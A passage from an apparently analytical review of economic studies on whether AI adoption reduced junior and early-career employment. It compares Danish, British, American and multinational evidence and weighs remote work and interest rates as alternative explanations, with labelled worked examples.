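The pattern within firms looks much like the American one. At firms that adopted AI, employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below trend in other occupations. Because these firms hired less, their number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. The decline was sharper among young graduates.

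Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Adopters and non-adopters stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this is weak evidence against other causes because the researchers estimated the trends from those same years. Small firms that grew unusually fast after the pandemic may have been more likely both to try AI early and to slow down afterwards.

In Denmark, industries more exposed to AI lost employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Studies of exposure can therefore overstate the effect of adoption. The American occupational gap could also partly reflect firms that were already shrinking, though the proportion may be different.

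### Why Danish adopters fell behind and multinational affiliates did not

Chandar and Klein Teeselink found suggestive evidence that total employment grew modestly at adopters' affiliates, while employment at Danish adopters fell 11% below trend. Firm size is the best explanation for the difference. By late 2025, Danish adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff were about 15% below trend, while larger ones stayed on trend. Small firms must therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the weight in the 11% average. The large Danish firms are the fairer comparison, and their result of no change from trend is not far from modest growth.

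Large Danish adopters moved staff out of exposed occupations while keeping their total headcount on trend. In the 41-country study, computer and mathematical roles, which are among the most exposed, became a larger share of the workforce at adopters. Company size can't explain why the mix of jobs moved in opposite directions, because both results concern mostly large companies.

The evidence on firm size is also more mixed than the September paper suggests. In the June slides, Bonin and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern when they gave firms with more employees more weight. If large adopters had stayed on trend, that weighting should have made the decline much smaller. A 60-person Danish subsidiary of a global bank could also count as a small firm in Denmark but as part of a multinational in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data.

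The definition of adoption could matter as well. Firms in the Danish survey report their own adoption, so the survey can identify adopters that have stopped recruiting. Job advertisements tend to miss these firms, which would tilt the multinational results towards growth. Chandar and Klein Teeselink reduce this problem by using foreign affiliates, though not for a group that is expanding everywhere. The best test would be to classify the same Danish firms by both methods and see whether the employment gap changes sign.

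Even surveys that ask firms directly about AI use can produce very different counts. The Danish slides put AI use at 41% of firms, the highest rate in the European Union and double the EU average. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey in which 60% of firms with fewer than ten workers used AI, as did almost 90% of those with at least 250. Part of this gap must come from differences in the questions or the choice of firms. If nearly all large companies already use AI in some form, a study of multinationals is comparing heavier users with lighter ones. Bonin and colleagues chose firms that adopted AI in 2023 partly because they think firms still without it by 2025 are no longer a credible comparison group.

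Danish evidence also suggests that definitions matter. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe Danish research that linked workers' use of chatbots in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records. It found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed work, but workplace adoption of chatbots did not drive it. The research covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and particular occupations instead of whole firms, so it could miss some of what Bonin and colleagues found.

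The type of employment data is a less likely reason for the clash with the multinational study, but it may help explain why the Danish results differ from those of Aldasoro and colleagues. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with firms' annual accounts, the confidence bands ran from roughly −8% to +5%, too wide to detect the decline. Aldasoro and colleagues used company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and found no adverse effect on employment. Their larger sample should give more precise estimates, but some of the difference could still come from using accounts.

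Denmark's national conditions are the weakest of the explanations. Its labour laws and economic conditions apply to both large and small firms, yet only the small adopters fell behind. These conditions could still affect small firms more, for instance if small firms have more trouble finding staff. The most direct test would be to compare Chandar and Klein Teeselink's estimate for Danish affiliates with Bonin and colleagues' result for large Danish firms.

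## What job advertisements and career profiles show, and the remote-work objection

Most international research on AI and junior work relies on job advertisements and online career profiles because they can cover many countries and show job levels, unlike most payroll records. These studies generally find fewer junior jobs or less junior hiring where firms adopted AI or were more exposed to it. Their findings on senior staff differ, and Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the fall.

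### British firms

Klein Teeselink's British study used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. According to PoliticsHome, a political news site, firms highly exposed to AI cut total employment by 4.5% on average after the release of ChatGPT, and junior positions by 5.8%. Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, reports that these firms became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies.

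Both outlets describe the decline as almost entirely among junior staff, which is hard to reconcile with the average falls of 5.8% in junior positions and 4.5% in total employment. If only juniors lost jobs, they would have to make up about 78% of a firm's staff for both figures to hold. At a firm where juniors were 30% of staff, total employment would fall by only about 1.7%. Klein Teeselink may define juniors broadly, or he may have estimated the two figures separately, in which case they need not be consistent with each other.

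The British firms shrank, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink found suggestive evidence of modest growth at adopters' affiliates. The British study sorts firms by exposure, so its exposed group includes firms that never adopted AI. Some of those firms may have stopped hiring because of the uncertainty that Klein Teeselink described to Singh.

### Postings in 39 countries

King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises research by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, who analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. In occupations with many AI-exposed tasks, postings fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT's release. Postings measure recruitment rather than total employment. With a fall of this size, a firm with 100 employees that normally advertises 20 posts a year would advertise about one fewer.

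Klein Teeselink and Carey found that the effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI takes over a human resources specialist's paperwork, the remaining work is mostly judgement and difficult conversations, which fewer people can do, so pay rises. If AI takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so pay falls. The researchers think this may be happening to junior software engineers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the wage gains as slight over two and a half years.

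This could also explain how juniors come to hold a smaller share of jobs in an occupation that is doing well. A new graduate can process paperwork but may not be ready to handle a dispute between a manager and an employee. If AI takes over the paperwork and only the disputes remain, the employer needs someone with experience, so the junior share falls while pay rises. The 6.1% figure covers postings at all levels, so it can't confirm this.

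Klein Teeselink and Carey found that job postings fell less in countries with stronger digital infrastructure, which complicates the finding that junior losses are somewhat deeper in richer and more digitised economies. Both findings can be true if senior recruitment fell less in those countries. For example, if juniors made up 30% of postings in a digitised economy, an 8% fall in junior postings and a 2% fall in senior postings would lower the total by 3.8%. In a less digitised economy with the same mix, falls of 6% and 5% would lower the total by 5.3%.

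Postings also fell more in countries with stricter employment protection. That supports the idea that dismissal rules can hurt newcomers, but it doesn't show what happened to the number of junior jobs, because the same rules also slow departures.

### American firms that adopted AI

The closest American counterpart to the 41-country study is Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026). They followed more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. To find adopters, they searched almost 200 million job postings for keywords, then used a language model to pick out from the matches the jobs that involved putting generative AI to use in the firm. By March 2025 they had identified 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the employment.

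Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by adoption date, they found no significant difference in the eight quarters before adoption and a fall of about 8% in the eight quarters after. Most of the decline came from slower hiring. Juniors left adopters less often than before, and promotions rose only slightly.

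Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change after 2022. Chandar and Klein Teeselink, by contrast, attribute most of the fall in the junior share to senior growth. The two sets of estimates give almost the same junior share for a firm that starts with 30 juniors and 70 seniors.

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* |
|---|---|---|
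| Juniors afterwards | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Seniors afterwards | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Total staff | 97.3 | 103.8 |
| Junior share | 28.1% | 28.0% |

So the two studies can find the same junior share even though the firm loses nearly three juniors in one and gains nearly five seniors in the other.

The American data, which cover a longer period, raise a doubt about whether AI adoption explains the growth in senior employment in the 41-country study. If adopters' senior staff had already been growing two percentage points a year faster than other firms', a gap of about 6% would open in three years even without AI. An event study should reveal such a trend before adoption, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data begin in January 2021, so they cover only about two years before the earliest adoptions, during an unusual period for hiring. Their abstract does not describe the years before adoption.

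Hosseini and Lichtinger have other evidence that points to AI. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior jobs. In the most exposed occupations, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 7% relative to the least exposed, while senior employment kept rising.

The decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to take over the work later. If firms overestimated what AI would soon do, some junior hiring could return.

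### Large firms in the United States and the European Union

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, applied the same method to large firms in the United States and the European Union, using data from January 2021 to October 2025. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm should not affect the result. Early-career employment fell in both regions after 2022, and it fell more in the more exposed groups.

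The raw declines differed between Europe and the United States, but they were similar in size once the researchers controlled for events at each firm. Some of the raw difference therefore came from how firms were doing generally. The decline was more closely associated with changes in entry-level jobs in Europe, and with large, highly exposed groups of occupations in the United States.

A similar decline in both regions is consistent with deeper losses in richer economies, because most of the European Union is rich by world standards. But the similarity suggests that income makes little difference among economies that are already well off.

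### GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinationals

Raymond and Dillon offer the strongest evidence that an AI tool caused firms to hire fewer juniors. A year after its scheduled contract review with GitHub, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot. Across all the firms with completed reviews, the number fell to about 51. But the reviews changed the decision at only a minority of firms, so the effect there must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring at those firms fell to about 39, a 29% reduction.

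Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at these firms, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Adopting Copilot lowered the share of junior technical recruits who went into coding-heavy jobs from 72% to 52%. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before.

Sixteen fewer recruits a quarter is a small change for a firm with 8,000 employees. If the reduction lasted a year and all of those recruits would have been juniors, the firm would have 64 fewer juniors. If juniors were initially 30% of staff, their share would fall by just over half a percentage point. A fall of 1.9 points would therefore require a longer period, a wider range of AI tools or growth in senior staff.

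Raymond and Dillon also checked whether firms moved technical hiring to India, where many of them have engineering centres. They found no sign of this, and their estimates suggest that hiring slowed somewhat more in India than at home. This is evidence against relocation as the reason junior losses were larger in rich countries. It also conflicts with the income pattern itself, at least for software, since the poorer country seems to have had the larger decline.

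### Why agreement between these studies counts for less than it seems

Hosseini and Lichtinger, Bagnoli and colleagues, and Raymond and Dillon all use employment data from the same database, Revelio Labs, which draws heavily on LinkedIn profiles. Klein Teeselink's UK study also uses LinkedIn profiles, and the 41-country study probably uses similar data.

| Study | Comparison | Source of employment data |
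|---|---|---|
| Klein Teeselink, UK | more and less exposed firms and occupations | LinkedIn profiles |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | adopters and non-adopters | Revelio Labs |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | more and less exposed occupations within firms | Revelio Labs |
| Raymond and Dillon | firms with earlier and later software reviews | Revelio Labs |

If new graduates began waiting longer to add a first job to their profiles, recent junior employment would look too low in every row. Comparing firms would remove most of that error, unless graduates at AI-using firms had changed their habits more than graduates elsewhere.

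When studies share an error, averaging them helps only up to a point. If each has an error of its own with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and they share another with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the average of $n$ studies is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{n}}$$

If the error specific to each study and the error shared by all of them are both two percentage points, one study has a standard error of 2.8 points and the average of four has 2.2. Adding more studies would not bring the standard error below two points.

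The studies share definitions too. Revelio's software assigns a seniority level to each job, so a flaw in how it classifies job titles would affect every study that uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger measure AI exposure with an index that Eloundou and colleagues created in 2024, as do Lambert and Schindler. Bagnoli and colleagues built their own measure from the tone of news coverage about tasks and jobs, and its rank correlation with the Eloundou index is only 0.58. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the Revelio data and found that the mix of workers stayed stable relative to official statistics as AI spread, and that the seniority levels showed no meaningful drift.

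Agreement between studies is more convincing when their data come from different sources. Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's records instead of job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted Copilot. The American and Danish payroll studies use no career profiles and also find declines among young or recently hired workers in exposed work. Finnish register data do not show such declines, so the agreement between the profile studies is not conclusive.

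### How remote work could reduce junior hiring

Lambert and Schindler argue that economists have been too quick to blame AI, because many of the same jobs became remote after the pandemic. They say remote work makes juniors less attractive to employers because supervising them takes more of their senior colleagues' time and they learn more slowly.

Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their teammates. The benefits were largest for younger and newer engineers. The same team estimates that remote work could account for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

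In Lambert and Schindler's model, the value of a junior to the firm is

$$V_J = \frac{p_J - w_J + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta_J}$$

Here $p_J$ is the yearly value of a junior's work minus the cost of supervision, and $w_J$ is the junior's pay. Juniors become seniors at a yearly rate $\lambda$ and leave at a rate $\delta_J$. $V_S$ is the value of a senior, and $r$ is the interest rate.

In an invented example, a junior brings in $5,000 a year more than he or she costs. Each year, 25% of juniors become seniors and 20% leave. The interest rate is 5%, and a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm. The junior is then worth $60,000, mostly because he or she may become a senior. If remote work lowers the promotion rate to 15% and adds $5,000 a year to the cost of supervision, the junior's value drops to $37,500.

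When juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the model gives the junior share of new hires as

$$z = \frac{V_J}{V_J + V_S}$$

In the example, that share falls from 37.5% to about 27%, although the firm has no AI.

### What remains of the AI effect

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. By their count, the junior share of new hires is now roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

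They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by how many of its advertisements in 2021 and 2022 offered remote work at least one day a week. They measured AI exposure with the Eloundou index. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

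They then estimated how much further the junior share of new hires fell for each standard deviation of exposure, first with each measure alone and then with both together. They made these estimates, in percentage points, by comparing occupations within states or regions and, separately, groups of occupations within firms.

| | Remote work alone | Remote work with AI included | AI alone | AI with remote work included |
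|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When remote work and AI are included in the same equation, the estimated effect of remote work is about 84% of its size without AI, while the AI effect is only about 30% of its size without remote work. The remaining AI effect is often too small to distinguish from zero. In the job postings, where Lambert and Schindler look at the share of advertisements that require three years' experience or less, the AI estimate even changes sign.

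The drop follows from a standard result about omitted variables:

$$b_{\text{AI alone}} = b_{\text{AI}} + d \times b_{\text{remote}}$$

where $d$ is how much remote-work exposure rises, on average, with each standard deviation of AI exposure. In the first row of the table, the figures imply that $d$ is about 0.65. Remote work then contributes 0.65 × −1.42, or −0.93 points, to an estimate that appears to be about AI.

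Lambert and Schindler repeated the analysis for each country. Remote work predicted a lower junior share of new hires in all four. AI exposure also remained significant only in the UK, and only when they compared occupations within its four nations. So the objection is weakest for the UK, one of the three countries that Business Standard names in its report on the 41-country study, but only in that comparison.

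Comparing these two measures is still a problem because the remote-work measure records what employers did, while the AI measure is a prediction of which tasks a language model could speed up. A measure of behaviour will often appear to explain more than a prediction does, even if both causes matter equally.

Jobs that people can do from home are usually done on a computer, with written instructions and digital results. Those are the jobs in which people can most easily use AI. In Henseke's European survey, workers in exposed jobs were much more likely to use AI in countries where people worked on computers all day. Remote-work exposure may therefore be, in part, a better measure of AI use than the AI index.

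Lambert and Schindler have a partial answer. When they replaced their measures with alternatives, including an Anthropic index based on how people use its AI model, remote work had the larger effect in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also simulated data in which AI caused the whole decline but the AI measure contained as much random noise as true information. The analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in fewer than 5% of cases. However, this simulation doesn't address the possibility that the remote-work measure picks up AI use.

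Timing doesn't settle the question either. The junior share of new hires turned downwards in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared and more than two years after the shift to remote work. Lambert and Schindler think employers changed their hiring once emergency remote work became permanent. That is plausible, and so is Hosseini and Lichtinger's suggestion that firms reacted to what they expected from AI. In some of the postings data, the decline began around 2020, which favours the remote-work explanation.

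Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion for the United States, where the results in the November 2025 version of their payroll study held when they excluded occupations that people can do remotely. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, but they have shown that researchers studying occupational exposure can easily mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. This is a serious problem for the British and transatlantic results.

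### Does comparing adopters with non-adopters answer the objection?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare companies that adopted AI with companies that did not. If a German bank and a French bank both have analysts in São Paulo who can work from home, but only the German bank adopted AI, the analysts' suitability for remote work can't explain why the two affiliates diverged. Lambert and Schindler criticize studies of exposure and exempt much of the research that measures AI in other ways.

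The reply fails if the German bank also lets more people work from home. Companies with modern systems and flexible managers may adopt both remote work and AI, and a parent company can pass both policies on to its affiliates.

Remote work could also add senior staff, especially at foreign affiliates. A company that no longer needs its managers to work at headquarters can hire an experienced engineer in Brazil on its Brazilian affiliate's payroll. If AI adopters did this more than other companies, their affiliates would gain senior staff for a reason unrelated to AI. The growth in senior employment therefore isn't evidence for AI over remote work as the cause.

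Lambert and Schindler's figures allow a rough estimate of how much remote work could explain. They matched firms with similar exposure and compared those that advertised any remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that advertised none. Recruitment later shifted away from juniors by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised such jobs.

A shift in recruitment changes the workforce only gradually. Imagine that every adopter's affiliate offered remote work and no control affiliate did. If each affiliate replaced 20% of its staff a year, three years of recruitment with a junior share 1.3 points lower would reduce the junior share of staff by

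$$1.3 \times (1 - 0.8^3) \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

That is about a third of the reported fall of 1.9 points, even under an extreme assumption. If 70% of adopters' affiliates and 50% of the controls offered remote work, remote work would explain only about 0.1 points. The effect could be larger at companies where most people work from home, since one remote advertisement is a crude sign of a company's policy. That would raise the estimate, as would faster turnover. Still, remote work would have to matter far more at these affiliates than at Lambert and Schindler's firms to explain the whole result.

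Adoption dates also help test the remote-work explanation. Most companies had settled their remote-work policies by 2022, while AI adoption continued into 2026. If remote work caused the fall, the junior share at a company that adopted AI in 2025 should already have been falling in 2023 and 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger found flat results for the eight quarters before adoption, which is evidence against the remote-work explanation. The test is much weaker for companies that adopted in early 2023, because both explanations predict a decline at the same time.

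Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that affects the firm's whole workforce equally, but not the effect of remote work, which is said to harm juniors in particular. Their controls for each industry and job level remove that effect only where firms in the same industry have similar remote-work policies.

The Copilot study's results are harder to explain by remote work. A firm's contract review date should be unrelated to how many people work from home, and the date had no effect on hiring for non-technical jobs such as accountancy. Many accountants can work remotely, so a hidden change in remote work should have affected their hiring too. This makes it very likely that AI reduced junior hiring in software, whatever effect remote work had elsewhere.

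Many of the 1.25 billion job postings behind the 41-country result presumably mention whether the job can be done from home. Chandar and Klein Teeselink should therefore be able to check the result directly by comparing adopters and non-adopters that offered similar amounts of remote work. Their abstract does not mention such a comparison. Lambert and Schindler could observe which firms offered remote work but had no comparable measure of which had adopted AI, so some of the effect they attribute to remote work may be due to AI.

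### Could remote work explain the income gradient?

Remote work could more easily explain why junior losses are somewhat deeper in richer and more digitised economies, where many more people have desk jobs and good internet connections. But the control affiliates are in the same countries as the adopters, so the gap in remote work between the two groups would have to be larger in richer countries, not just the overall level.

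In the following invented example, AI has the same effect in both economies, and working from home lowers junior employment by 5% in the jobs concerned.

| | Richer economy | Poorer economy |
|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs open to remote work, adopters' affiliates | 70% | 30% |
| Junior jobs open to remote work, control affiliates | 50% | 25% |
| Difference in points | 20 | 5 |
| Extra junior losses at adopters | 1.0% | 0.25% |

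The richer economy appears to lose an extra 0.75% of its junior jobs to AI, and "somewhat deeper" may mean no more than that. So remote work could cause the difference between countries even if its effect is too small to cause the average fall.

Testing this would require evidence from poorer countries, but Lambert and Schindler's four countries are all rich. The 39-country postings give some reason for doubt. If remote work drove the decline in exposed occupations, postings should have fallen most where digital infrastructure was strongest, but Klein Teeselink and Carey found the reverse. But their result includes senior postings, and good infrastructure could support senior recruitment while remote work reduced junior recruitment.

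Multinationals may also apply one remote-work policy everywhere. A bank that calls its staff back to the office in London may do the same in Nairobi. The gap in remote work between its affiliates and a competitor's would then be similar in both cities, and remote work could not explain why London lost more junior jobs.

### Interest rates and the correction after pandemic hiring

Central banks in many countries raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as technology companies were reversing a burst of pandemic hiring. Raymond and Dillon find that at firms that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. They estimate that broader economic conditions account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022.

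Higher interest rates don't obviously favour seniors over juniors, though. In the earlier example from Lambert and Schindler's model, a senior who brings in $15,000 a year more than their salary is worth $100,000 to the firm if the interest rate is 5% and 10% of seniors leave each year. If the interest rate rises to 9%, a senior's value falls by about 21% and a junior's by about 24%. The firm hires fewer people, but the junior share of new hires falls by less than one percentage point.

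Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether unexpected changes in interest rates affected juniors differently at AI-adopting firms and found no evidence that they did. The decline in junior employment they found at these firms also remained after they controlled for changes in each industry at each job level, which should account for most of the slump in technology.

If the fall were a correction after overhiring, junior employment at adopters should have grown unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 before it fell. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data show no such growth, only a brief dip in early 2021. This is harder to check in the 41-country data, which begin in the middle of the pandemic. But a correction would mostly reduce staff, so it can't readily explain why senior employment grew 6.7% more at adopters' affiliates than at the controls.
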